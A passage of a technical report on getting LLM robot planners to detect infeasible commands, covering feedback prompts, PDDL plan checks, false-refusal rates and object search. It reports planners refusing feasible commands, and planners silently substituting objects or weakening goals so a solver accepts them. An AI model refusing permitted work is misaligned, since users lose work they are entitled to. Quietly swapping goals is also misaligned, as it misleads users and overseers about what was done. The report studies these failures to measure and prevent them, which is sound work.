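A builder can also check the planner's answer for mistakes and ask for a revision. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty and colleagues tried two feedback messages on three small models. In the general message, they told the model that its previous response "is inconsistent with the scene information" and asked it to refine the answer. In the specific message, they made the same request but named the objects the model had invented, for example by stating that the scene does not contain a dishwasher.

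The table gives POPE scores in VirtualHome, meaning the share of missing objects that the model's output still mentioned.

| Change to the scene | Model | No feedback | General message | Objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed object removed | Llama-3-8B | 36.6% | 30.9% | 5.2% |
| Needed object removed | Gemma-2-9B | 46.6% | 43.0% | 19.6% |
| Needed object removed | Qwen-14B | 47.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |
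| Scene replaced | Llama-3-8B | 66.5% | 59.1% | 25.4% |
| Scene replaced | Gemma-2-9B | 66.8% | 60.6% | 34.7% |
| Scene replaced | Qwen-14B | 70.7% | 55.4% | 42.4% |

A message listing the objects the planner had invented helped much more than a general one. When the scene contained nothing the task required, Qwen-14B still mentioned 42.4% of the missing objects after receiving such a list.

Refusals and substitutes both have a POPE score of zero, so the study cannot show whether the models replaced the invented objects with one or the other. Chakraborty and colleagues did count refusals and empty plans, but only for five larger models that received no feedback.

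Substitution is a real possibility because both messages ask for a better answer and neither mentions that the task may be impossible. The CHAIR scores also weakly suggest it. With the scene replaced, the general message cut Qwen-14B's CHAIR score, the share of invented objects in its output, from 50.6% to 18.9%, a much steeper fall than in its POPE score. That could happen if the revised goals included more objects from the scene, such as a shower in place of a washing machine, or if the model named each missing object fewer times. The message that named the invented objects led to a slightly higher CHAIR score than the general message, at 20.8%.

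A builder can add the missing option, reporting infeasibility, to the message: "The scene does not contain a dishwasher. If you cannot carry out the command without one, report that instead of revising the goal." *HEAL* did not test such a message, so the builder would have to count how often the planner then refuses and how often it makes a substitution.

The program should send feedback only after it has found an error. If it sent the general message after every answer, it would label correct refusals as inconsistent with the scene. But a message triggered only by invented objects would miss cases where the planner substitutes another object from the scene without saying so.

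### Forbidding workarounds

A prompt can explicitly forbid substitution. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested such a prompt on software agents, language models that call tools such as a payment service. An agent's list of tools resembles a robot planner's list of skills. Under this prompt, the agent must assess before it starts whether the available tools are sufficient. If they are not, it must reply only with "STOP" and what is missing. It may not fill the gap from its own knowledge or try a workaround with unrelated tools.

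To create infeasible tasks, the researchers had three models complete tasks from four existing datasets, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This turned 2,327 tasks into 1,036 infeasible ones. Annotators checked 283 of these and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In most of the others, a remaining tool could do the same job, such as a search engine replacing a dictionary. A builder could remove skills from a robot planner's list in the same way and then check that the tasks are infeasible, since a robot without its "open door" skill may still be able to push the door open.

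The table shows results for five of the nine models, averaged over the four datasets. The combined score is the share of all tasks, original and infeasible, that the agent handled correctly by completing the task or stopping.

| Model | Continued with infeasible tasks | Completed original tasks | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% | 60.7% |
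| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% | 47.2% |

Even GPT-5.5 continued with nearly a quarter of the infeasible tasks despite the explicit prohibition. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which an agent correctly answered a supposedly infeasible task, and in 91 of them it had called none of the required tools. The models may have memorised the answers from public datasets. Some of these failures have no close equivalent in robotics, where a task such as putting a mug in a dishwasher requires physical action.

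Reasoning helped some models follow this prompt. It reduced how often Qwen3.5-35B continued from 75.7% to 61.1% and how often Qwen3.5-122B did from 72.4% to 57.8%, but raised the rate from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest Qwen model. In the RoboAbstention test where more reasoning reduced abstention, the prompt did not mention declining. A builder who adds permission to decline should therefore retest the reasoning settings.

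Splitting the work between two models made a larger difference. Qwen3.5-122B continued with 57.8% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone. When it only planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan, the pair continued with 2.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a separate planning stage exposes missing tools because the planner has to identify what the task requires before execution begins. However, they tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so the 2.6% could partly reflect a planner that stops too readily.

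For the household robot with the mug, a prompt could combine the useful parts like this:

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Permission | "Reporting that you cannot carry out a command is a correct answer." |
| Check | "Before planning, list the objects and skills that the command requires." |
| Conditions | "Decline if the scene lacks a required object, if you lack a required skill, if the result is physically impossible or if the requirements contradict each other." |
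| Reason | "Name the object, skill or requirement that prevents you." |
| Workarounds | "Do not use a different object or action unless the user has agreed to it." |
| Duty to act | "Otherwise, carry out the command, even if it is unusual or difficult." |
| Examples | The same command in a home with a dishwasher and in one without |

The paired example shows the planner that the answer depends on the scene. In the prompts from Yeke and colleagues, refusals and questions outnumber actions eight to one. The condition about objects assumes that the planner has information about the whole scene, so a robot that can look around needs different wording. The full prompt is untested, and its most likely side effect is that the planner will refuse commands the robot could carry out.

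### Counting false refusals

A planner that declined every command would score 100% on RoboAbstention, so the results above cannot show whether the prompts made the models better at recognising which commands to decline or just more likely to decline any command.

*When Robots Should Say “I Don’t Know”* pairs questions a robot can answer from what it has seen with questions it cannot. The researchers tested two prompts about abstaining, one coarse and one fine-grained, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, and with HM-EQA, an agent that explores a simulated home before it answers. The rates given below for answerable questions are calculated from the published recall and precision.

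| System | Prompt | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Default | 28.6% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Coarse | 75.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fine-grained | 61.9% | 41.2% |
| HM-EQA | Default | 27.2% | 20.7% |
| HM-EQA | Coarse | 81.5% | 64.7% |
| HM-EQA | Fine-grained | 99.5% | 100% |

With the coarse prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified many more unanswerable questions, but it also declined to answer more than half of the answerable ones. Its accuracy in telling the two apart stayed at about 60%. The fine-grained prompt made HM-EQA useless, because it then abstained on all 184 answerable questions and all but one of the unanswerable ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, still rose from 36.8% to 66.4%, so a builder who relied on F1 would have chosen that prompt.

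These systems answered questions and are weaker than current planners, so the figures do not predict what Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 would do. *WebArena* (2023), an older test of web agents, found the same side effect in a much larger model, GPT-4. The prompt told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Without that instruction, its success on feasible tasks rose from 8.6% to 13.0%, while its success on impossible ones fell from 77.8% to 44.4%. GPT-4 could not reliably tell when the instruction applied. The instruction was usable, though, since people who received largely the same guidelines recognised every impossible task in their sample and completed 77.3% of the feasible ones.

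Even a low rate of false refusal matters if most commands are feasible. Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 commands, of which 50 are infeasible, and its planner refuses 90% of the infeasible commands and 5% of the feasible ones. It then makes 45 correct refusals and about 48 false ones, so slightly more than half of its refusals are wrong.

In general, if r is the share of commands that are infeasible, d the share of those that the planner declines, and f the share of feasible commands that it refuses:

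correct share of refusals = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

With d at 90% and f at 5%, the result depends heavily on r:

| Infeasible commands | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 15% |

In a home where one command in a hundred is infeasible, most of this planner's refusals would be wrong, and the user would have good reason to ignore them. The same planner's refusals would look highly reliable in a test with equal numbers of feasible and infeasible commands. The builder should therefore measure d and f separately, then calculate how often refusals would be correct for the mix of commands expected in use.

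Whether the prompt is worth adding also depends on how serious each error is. Derner's *CATWAY* assigns a penalty of 3 to attempting an infeasible command and 4 to refusing a clear one. If the planner in the example declined 18% of the infeasible commands and none of the feasible ones without the prompt, it would attempt 41 infeasible commands, for a total penalty of 123. With the prompt, it would attempt five infeasible commands and refuse about 48 feasible ones, for a total of about 205. The prompt would reduce the total penalty only if the planner refused fewer than about 2.8% of the feasible commands. If attempting an infeasible command could break something and the builder raised that penalty to 9, the limit would be about 8.5%.

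Cheng and colleagues' combined score penalises false refusals but does not separate them from tasks the agent attempted and failed. It can also reward stopping too often. On τ-bench, a customer-service dataset that contributed 165 original tasks and 107 infeasible ones, an agent that always stopped would score 39.3%, while none of the nine models working alone scored above 37.1%.

*AgentAbstain* scores tasks in pairs, and an agent gets credit only if it acts on the version it should carry out and abstains on the other. Always acting and always abstaining therefore both score zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

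In a paired test for a robot planner, the feasible commands should include some that a cautious planner might refuse. If the command is to put a mug in the dishwasher, for example, the mug could be partly hidden, the scene description could call it a "cup", or the dishwasher could be behind a cabinet panel that the description mentions. If the planner refuses none of about 300 varied feasible commands, we can be 95% confident that its false-refusal rate is below 1% for commands of that kind. If it refuses some, the reasons it gives can show which condition in the prompt is too broad.

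## Checking a plan against the scene and the robot's abilities

A prompt can tell a planner not to use a dishwasher that isn't there, but the planner may do it anyway. A builder can therefore add software that checks each plan before the robot moves. Four checks are useful:

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Name check | Whether every object in the plan is in the scene |
| Precondition check | Whether each step is possible in the state that the previous step leaves |
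| Solver check | Whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal |
| Goal check | Whether the goal still names what the user asked for |

The name, precondition and solver checks all reject a plan that uses a dishwasher that isn't in the scene. A plan that puts the mug in the washing machine passes those three checks, because the robot can carry it out, and fails only the goal check.

### Describing the kitchen in PDDL

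Most of these checks need a formal description of the scene and the robot's actions, which engineers usually write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). As *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a PDDL task consists of two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can hold, and the actions, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects present, the facts true at the start, and the goal. A solver, a conventional search program, reads both files and looks for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true.

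For a household robot with a single gripper, the domain file might include these actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an item | The robot is beside the item and its gripper is empty | The robot holds the item |
| Open a container | The robot is beside the container and its gripper is empty | The container is open |
| Put an item in a container | The robot holds the item and is beside the open container | The item is in the container and the gripper is empty |

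The problem file lists the mug, the counter, the sink and the washing machine. The mug is on the counter, the washing machine is closed, and the sink counts as a container that is always open. The goal that matches the user's command is (inside mug dishwasher).

### Running the plans through the checks

The name check compares every object in the plan with the list of objects in the scene. A plan that uses the dishwasher fails at once, while plans that use the sink or the washing machine pass.

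The precondition check simulates the plan one step at a time and updates the facts after each step. Suppose the plan is to pick up the mug, go to the washing machine, open it, put the mug inside and start the machine. The check stops at "open it" because the gripper is already holding the mug. The planner then revises the plan so that the robot opens the washing machine before it fetches the mug, which makes every step possible. The revised plan would break the mug, whereas the original would have left it intact because the robot would have got stuck at the closed door.

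The solver check ignores the planner's steps and looks for its own plan to reach the goal. It rejects the goal (inside mug dishwasher) because the problem file contains no dishwasher, but it finds a plan for (inside mug sink). If the solver tries every possibility without finding a plan, then no plan works. The name and precondition checks can't establish this, because they can only show that a particular plan fails. If the solver runs out of time, a plan may still exist.

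The object list has to come from the robot's record of the scene. If the language model writes the whole problem file, it can list a dishwasher that isn't in the scene, and the solver will find a valid plan for using it.

The goal check compares the goal with the command. The user asked for the dishwasher, so a goal that names the washing machine fails.

| Planner's goal | Name check | Precondition check | Solver check | Goal check |
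|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in the dishwasher | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Mug in the sink | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Mug in the washing machine, washing machine on | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Empty goal | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The goal that names the dishwasher passes the goal check because it is what the user wanted. A builder therefore needs both the goal check and the solver check. If a goal matches the command, the scene description is complete, and no sequence of actions reaches the goal, the command is infeasible. The software should report this to the user instead of prompting the planner for an achievable goal.

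### Executable plans with the wrong goal

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much a solver helps a planner and where it doesn't. It compares several planners on seven simulated household tasks, all using GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model. In ReAct, the model picks the next skill after each observation. In VLM-TAMP, the model writes subgoals and a PDDL solver works out the steps. Each planner ran 450 times.

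| Share of runs | ReAct | VLM-TAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted a step without its preconditions | 46.0% | 13.8% |
| Failed after putting an object in the wrong place | 29.3% | 26.9% |
| Failed without putting a needed object in place | 12.9% | 34.9% |
| Tried to use an object that did not exist | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Completed the task | 45.3% | 32.0% |

The planner with the solver made far fewer precondition errors than the other planner but put objects in the wrong place almost as often. It also completed fewer tasks. In some runs it finished all its subgoals and stopped before the task was complete, because reaching the last subgoal did not trigger a check of the whole task. The two planners also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the solver. Nor does it measure how well either planner reports a missing object, because when a scene lacked an object the task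 needed, Muriki and colleagues dropped the scoring criteria that depended on it.

Training can also lead a model to write the wrong goal. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write PDDL, with a solver as the only outside source of feedback. They point out that a solver checks the files the model wrote, not the request behind them, so a model can get a good result by weakening the goal or removing a constraint. Their training method aims to limit this. On four sets of planning problems, the trained model succeeded on 70.8%, but only 66.3% of its answers were both successful and faithful to the task. About 6% of its successes solved a different problem from the one in the text.

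The equivalent failure for a robot planner is to substitute something else without telling the user, as with the shower in *HEAL*. Outputs in that paper that contained no invented objects were often not refusals either.

### How to check the goal

One option is to have a second language model compare the goal with the command. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, did this after checking the format, the names and the solver's plan. They then judged 24 of the outputs by hand, using GPT-4.1 mini as the model under test:

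| Judged by hand | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the description | 9 | 8 |
| Not faithful | 3 | 4 |

The model agreed with the human judgement in 13 of 24 cases, little better than chance. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful problems and rejected nearly half of the faithful ones. The sample is small and the model is old, but a builder who relies on such a check should measure both kinds of error first. *PDDL-ART* (2026), a system that learns PDDL from demonstrations, also compares the finished plan with the intended task, and the paper describes this step as only a proxy.

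Another option is to write down the goal before planning and test the plan against it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the example of "move all the dishes from the table to the sink" with two dishes on the table. A plan that moves one dish may look likely to succeed, but it fails a goal condition that requires both. But in that system, the language model predicts the goal from the command and the list of objects in the scene. If the command names a dishwasher and the list has a sink but no dishwasher, the model could write the sink into the goal, and a plan that uses the sink would then pass.

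It is safer to record what the command requires before the model sees the scene. For the mug command, the record would contain the objects "mug" and "dishwasher" and the intended result, the mug inside the dishwasher. The planner then has to match each entry to a particular object in the scene, and ordinary software checks that their categories agree. The software accepts "cup" for "mug" if a table lists them as synonyms. It finds no match for "dishwasher", so the robot reports this or asks the user about it. The record should also include quantities and restrictions, such as "all the dishes" or "don't use the stairs", because a planner can drop those as easily as it can swap an object.

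The comparison shouldn't be stricter than the command. If the user only says "clean the mug", the sink is a legitimate choice and no substitution has taken place. A command to write an email doesn't name a computer, so there is no noun to compare.

### OntoPlan on infeasible commands

OntoPlan, the planner from Nam and colleagues, combines several of these checks. It splits the work among four language-model roles that share a record of the task:

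| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Flow Orchestrator | Decides whether to ask the user, search the scene or go on to the goal |
| Scene Explorer | Searches the map of the building and lists what it found and did not find |
| Task Formalizer | Writes the final goal, along with conditions that must hold throughout or at some point |
| Planning Manager | Puts the goals in order, calls the solver and approves or revises the plan |

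If the user asks for the mug to go in the dishwasher and the scene has no dishwasher, the Scene Explorer should list it as not found, and the Flow Orchestrator can then ask the user about it. If neither catches the problem, the Task Formalizer can request another search, and its prompt forbids inventing object identifiers. The solver takes the current state directly from the map, so the language model cannot add a dishwasher to the problem file. When the solver fails, the Planning Manager may reorder or adjust the goals, but its prompt forbids dropping a condition. This rule makes it harder to get a plan by weakening the goal, but no separate software compares the goal with the command.

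Nam and colleagues compared OntoPlan with two earlier planners, SayPlan and DELTA, on ten infeasible commands. In SayPlan, a language model searches a text version of the map and writes the steps itself. In DELTA, a language model writes the PDDL files and a solver finds the steps. All three planners used GPT-4o.

| Planner | Asked or reported | Plan for the wrong object or goal | Plan that could not run | No plan |
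|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoPlan | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SayPlan | Not available | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| DELTA | Not available | 1 | 1 | 8 |

SayPlan and DELTA could not ask the user questions, so the best they could do with an infeasible command was return no plan. A missing plan is weak evidence that they recognised the problem, because SayPlan also returned no plan for 51 of 150 feasible commands, and DELTA for 84. Most of DELTA's failures came from errors in its own files. In 61 cases the file used objects it had not declared, usually rooms, doors or stairs, and in 18 it left out facts about the starting state. If a builder had made DELTA reply "I can't do that" whenever it returned no plan, it would have wrongly refused 56% of the feasible commands.

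Nam and colleagues separated these causes with a test that builders can copy. When the solver found no plan for a well-formed file, they added the true facts about the objects the file listed, then any missing objects, and noted which addition made the problem solvable. Robot software with a trustworthy map can run the same test before it tells the user that a command is infeasible.

OntoPlan's nine responses also vary in quality. Its replies about the skateboard and the stairs appeared earlier in this report, and these are the other eight commands:

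| Command | Obstacle | OntoPlan's response |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the chair from the kitchen on floor A | No chair in that kitchen | Reported this and asked for another location |
| Fetch the remote control from the side table | No remote control in the building | Reported none on the side tables and asked where it was |
| Put the refrigerator in the microwave | The refrigerator is too big | Gave the size as the reason and asked what the user wanted to achieve |
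| Bring all five books from the living room | Only three books there | Reported this and asked whether to bring the three |
| Take the juice from the laundry room to the kitchen | No laundry room | Replied that the juice was already in the kitchen |
| Take the briefcase out of the storage cabinet | No briefcase in the building | Asked for the briefcase's colour and size |
| Fetch the laptop from the 4th floor | The building has only three floors | Reported no laptops on the 4th floor and asked for another location |
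| Turn on the book in the bedroom | A book cannot be turned on | Planned to turn on a lamp |

Six of the nine responses named a real obstacle, counting the skateboard and the stairs. The reply about the juice may be all the user needs, although it doesn't mention that there is no laundry room. The other two are misleading because a user could spend several minutes describing a briefcase that isn't there, or conclude that the building has a fourth floor without laptops.

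Replacing the book with the lamp is a silent substitution. It passes the name, precondition and solver checks because the lamp exists and the robot can switch it on. The lamp may even be what the user meant, since they had said they wanted to read before bed. But a goal check would have caught the mismatch between "book" in the command and "lamp" in the goal, and the robot could have asked the user about it.

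OntoPlan's search tool may make such swaps more likely. When a narrow search finds nothing, the tool can widen it and return a hint with similar categories, which the Scene Explorer's prompt recommends following. This helps when the user says "couch" and the map's label is "sofa", but for "dishwasher", the most similar category could be "washing machine". The tool finds similar categories by comparing embeddings, so it has the same weakness as the step-matching method from 2022 that could replace one appliance with another. A builder can keep the hints but mark them as "similar, not requested". The planner could then mention the washing machine to the user but leave it out of the goal unless the user agrees.

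Plans for the feasible commands could also be executable but wrong. OntoPlan returned 149 plans for the 150 commands, and all 149 ran without breaking a precondition. It still failed 17 tasks, 13 of them because it had matched the user's words to the wrong object or place. For example, it took "the study" to mean a bedroom when there was a home office. The solver and its feedback still improved results. Task success fell from 89% to 31% when Nam and colleagues had the language model write the steps directly without them.

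Nine out of ten is a promising result, but with so few commands the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. OntoPlan also had a complete map from the benchmark's annotations, which a robot relying on its camera would not have. The test didn't measure how often OntoPlan would ask unnecessary questions, because on the feasible commands an automatic reply told it to stop asking and make reasonable assumptions.

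### Judging feasibility before planning

A builder without a PDDL description can ask a language model whether the robot could do the task. In *HELP*, Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues (2025) run such a feasibility estimator before their planner. It takes as input the command and a description of the robot's three skills: moving to an object, picking it up and putting it down. If it outputs "Not feasible", the robot doesn't start and the software notifies the user.

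They tested it on 200 commands, half of them feasible, and it judged 77% of them correctly. It rejected "write Python code" and "plan a day trip to a nearby city", but it wrongly accepted "assemble a jigsaw puzzle" and "fold and put away the laundry". The laundry error may come from the prompt, where one worked example labels a command to fold all the objects in a box as feasible, although the robot has no skill for folding. Most of the prompt's examples of infeasible commands are also easy to recognise, such as baking a cake "using only thoughts".

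The 77% is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say how many of the 46 errors were false refusals. If none were, the estimator caught only 54 of the 100 infeasible commands; if all were, it caught all 100 but also refused 46 feasible ones.

The estimator doesn't receive any information about the scene. "Put the mug in the dishwasher" is an ordinary pick-and-place request, so the estimator would probably accept it whether or not the home has a dishwasher. It can screen for missing capabilities using little compute, but it can't screen for missing objects. A solver with a proper domain file would handle the laundry better, because no action in the file produces folded clothes. However, the planner might then leave out the folding and write a goal that only puts the laundry away, which the goal check would need to catch.

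### Feedback from errors during execution

Some problems appear only once the robot has started. Three of 15 trials of *HELP* on a real robot failed, for reasons such as the robot dropping an object or not finding it, and the system had no way to recover. Many planners therefore send the error back to the language model and ask for a new plan. The result depends a great deal on the wording of the message.

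*Grounding LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback* (Bhat, Kaypak and colleagues, 2024) gives the model the raw error message and asks for an updated plan "such that this error does not occur again". The prompt limits the model to the listed objects and actions and gives it no option to say that the task is impossible. If the error is that there is no dishwasher, a plan that uses the sink fully satisfies the prompt. A second model turns each step into a robot command and can skip a step that has no matching action or object. If it skips "put the mug in the dishwasher", the robot carries on with the rest of the plan without telling the user.

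*Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning* (2025) goes further. After an error, its software lists the valid combinations of action and object in the scene, and the language model proposes one. If that fails, the model tries another, using a memory of earlier attempts to avoid repeating them. This is a sensible way to deal with a stuck drawer, but if the dishwasher is missing, the robot could try the available substitutes until it found one that could hold the mug.

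More specific errors help. *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach* (2026) distinguishes an object that is too far away, one that is out of view and one that does not exist, and has a separate message for each. In that system all three messages lead to a revised plan, but a builder can send them to different places:

| Error | Next step |
|---|---|
| The mug is out of reach | Move closer and try again |
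| The dishwasher is not in view | Look for it, or ask the user where it is |
| The complete scene description contains no dishwasher | Stop planning and report this to the user |

A limit on retries is a poor way to decide when to tell the user that a command cannot be carried out. *CoPAL* (Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues, 2023) checks each step's format, object names and preconditions. Simple rules repair minor errors, for example by having the robot free a hand. For other errors, including wrong object names, the language model receives a message with the error, the reason and a suggestion, and writes a new plan. After five such attempts, the system gives up and tells the user. If a command required a dishwasher that wasn't there, the user would find out only if none of the five attempts produced a workable substitute.

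*CoPAL* also tested this kind of feedback in 600 simulated trials of mixing cocktails. Only 5.7% of the plans were executable without replanning, but all of them were with the rules and messages that explained each error. Only 87% of the executable plans made the right drink, and this share did not depend on whether the plan had been easy to execute. The usual mistakes were a missing ingredient or one that didn't belong.

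The message can instead let the model ask for help. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), the prompt after a failed step lets the model choose between replanning and asking a human operator. The operator can then control the robot remotely or place the object on top of the robot, and the planner continues from there. One sample request reads, "The target object could not be found, so please grasp it instead". This wording assumes that the object exists, so when the robot can't find a dishwasher, the request should also invite the operator to say that there isn't one.

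*InteLiPlan* (Ly, Lu and Havoutis, 2024) checks for two common errors before the arm moves. A vision module reports whether the requested object is in view, and a motion module reports whether the robot's whole body can reach it without a collision. If either check fails, the planner names the problem and asks the user for guidance. If the user replies that the object is in the cupboard, for example, the planner adds a step to open the cupboard. The reach check covers a limit that a PDDL file often leaves out, since a robot listed as "beside the shelf" may still be unable to reach the top.

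Ly and colleagues trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on 300 examples of such exchanges. In tests with new commands and new objects, it explained the failure and recovered from it in 95% of cases, compared with 36% for the same model with only a prompt. On two real robots, it planned correctly in all 20 trials with one failure and in 18 of 20 with two failures in a row. Ly and colleagues assumed that the user can supply the missing information, so the tests don't show what the planner would do if the user replied that the object wasn't in the house. The reach check can also miss a path that exists, because it samples a limited number of positions. When the check finds no path, the planner should say that it found no way to reach the object, which leaves the user free to move it closer.

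## Searching before reporting that an object is missing

Checking a plan against a list of objects can show that an object is missing only if the list is complete. A robot that builds the list from its own camera has usually seen only part of the home. If it sees no mug, the mug may be behind the kettle, in a cupboard or in another room. To justify reporting that the mug is missing, the robot has to search for it or ask someone who knows.

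*POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026) describes the usual situation in a home. The robot has a map of the large furniture but not of mugs and glasses, because people move those often. Other items may also partly or fully hide the one it needs. The robot can therefore establish that a dishwasher is missing more easily than it can establish that a mug is missing.

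### Updating the estimate after each failed look

Suppose a robot is looking for a mug in the kitchen. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the mug is there, and d the chance that one look finds it if it is. After n failed looks, the probability that the mug is in the kitchen is:

p(1 − d)^n / (p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p)

The numerator is the probability that the mug is in the kitchen and the robot missed it every time it looked. The denominator adds the probability that the mug was never there. The formula assumes that the robot never mistakes something else for the mug.

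If p = 0.8 and d = 0.7, then after three failed looks the numerator is 0.8 × 0.3³ = 0.0216, and the result is 0.0216 / 0.2216, or about 10%.

| Failed looks | Chance that the mug is in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 5 | 1% |

If the robot looks once and doesn't find the mug, the mug is still probably in the kitchen, so reporting it missing then would be wrong more than half the time.

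The user's command gives some indication of where the object is. *VLN-NF* cites a psychology experiment in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven trials. If that rate held at home, a user who said an object was in the kitchen would be right about 86% of the time.

When the user is wrong, the mug is often somewhere else in the home. A failed search makes every unsearched place more likely, as in this invented example, where the robot checks the kitchen counter with a 90% chance of seeing the mug if it is there:

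| Where the mug might be | Before | After finding nothing on the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen counter | 50% | 9% |
| Kitchen cupboard | 20% | 36% |
| Living room | 20% | 36% |
| Not in the home | 10% | 18% |

The robot has good evidence that the mug is not on the counter but very little that it is not in the home. Search planners have long used this kind of reasoning. Air France Flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, and two years of searches failed to find the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues then calculated where it was likely to be, taking those searches into account, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). The next search, guided by their map, found the wreck within a week.

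### Looks that fail for the same reason

The formula also assumes that looks are independent: if the mug is there, one miss does not make the next miss more likely. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014), a mathematical treatment of searches whose target may be absent, makes the same assumption. The assumption often fails in a kitchen, because a mug in a closed cupboard cannot be seen from any angle.

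Suppose that a mug in the kitchen has a 20% chance of being in a closed cupboard, and that each look has an 87.5% chance of finding it if it is not. One look then finds a mug that is in the kitchen with probability 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, as before. But after three failed looks, the chance that the mug is in the kitchen is 45% instead of 10%, and more looks cannot bring it below 44% unless the robot opens the cupboard.

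*Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) gives repeated observations of an object less weight to account for related looks. The second counts as 1/√2 of an observation and the third as 1/√3. If a builder applied the same discount to failed looks, three would count as about 2.3, and the estimate in the original example would be 20% instead of 10%.

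Koh and colleagues' robot arm keeps separate probabilities for a target that is present but unseen and one that is absent. If it detects no objects at first, these start at 81% and 19%. The calculation doesn't account for views without the target, so those views leave both figures unchanged. By contrast, with d = 0.7, the formula above would reduce the 81% to about 11% after three looks. They therefore state that when the robot defers, it is declining to grasp, not certifying that the target is absent. If software translated "defer" into "there is no mug here", that claim would be unsupported.

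A search also counts only if the robot actually looks. When the researchers made the real robot's camera movements fail, the robot ended those trials by wrongly deferring.

### Searching stored images first

A robot that has already been around the home can start by searching its saved images. Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026), in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, tested this in eight scanned apartments with 100 queries per apartment, 30% of them for absent objects. In the first three rows below, the system retrieves the five images whose captions best match the query, then decides whether any of them contains the object. SAM3 is an object detector.

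| How the system decides | Present objects found | Absent objects correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the captions | 76.8% | 8.5% |
| SAM3 checks the five images | 63.8% | 92.5% |
| A language model reads the captions and SAM3's scores | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| SAM3 checks every stored image | 72.5% | 67.6% |

The language model almost never reported an absent object as missing when it had only captions. It could infer nearby dish soap from a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner, much as small models in *HEAL* inferred a washing machine from a laundry command. Checking every image with SAM3 did worse than checking five, because each extra image is another chance to mistake something for the target.

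Even the most cautious version cannot determine on its own whether an object is missing. If p is 0.8 and SAM3 finds nothing in the five images, the chance that the object is there may still be as high as 61%, allowing for the detector's false alarms. The stored images may also be out of date. But the search is useful as a first check because it takes less than two seconds, while running the detector on 1,000 images takes about five minutes.

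### When to stop

The robot should stop when another look costs more than it is likely to save. Let b be the current probability that the object is in the area, W the cost of wrongly reporting it missing, and c the cost of one look. Reporting now has an expected cost of bW. Looking once more and then reporting, if the look fails, costs c + b(1 − d)W. Another look is therefore worthwhile if:

b × d × W > c

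With p = 0.8 and d = 0.7, the robot should stop after this many failed looks:

| Cost of a wrong report, in looks | Stop when b falls below | Failed looks before reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 1 |
| 10 | 14% | 3 |
| 20 | 7% | 4 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 5 |

A wrong report about a mug might send the user on a short walk, while one about medicine could matter much more. Because b falls quickly, treating a wrong report as ten times worse adds only two or three looks here. If the looks are not independent, b falls more slowly and the same rule could keep the robot looking at a closed cupboard indefinitely, so the builder also needs to limit repeated views.

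Koh and colleagues set a penalty of 0.004 for moving the camera to one side, 0.160 for removing a cover, and 0.8 for deferring when the target is present. Their planner considers up to three actions ahead, but a simpler rule, which compares an action's penalty with the expected deferral penalty it avoids, gives a sense of what these numbers imply. If each action had a 70% chance of revealing a target that was present, moving the camera would be worthwhile if the target had more than a 0.7% chance of being there, and removing the cover if it had more than a 29% chance. Asking the user where the object is can also be treated as a way of looking, and it may have the lowest penalty.

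A robot that stops searching only when it finds the object has no way to end the search if the object is absent. In real-robot trials, *RPT* (2026) required the detector to be sufficiently confident before ending a search, and it warns that the robot may never finish if this requirement is too strict. *RoboFind* (2026), a robot that looks for people's belongings, checks each candidate object and resumes searching if it cannot verify the match. This check keeps the robot from accepting the wrong object, but the search still needs a limit.

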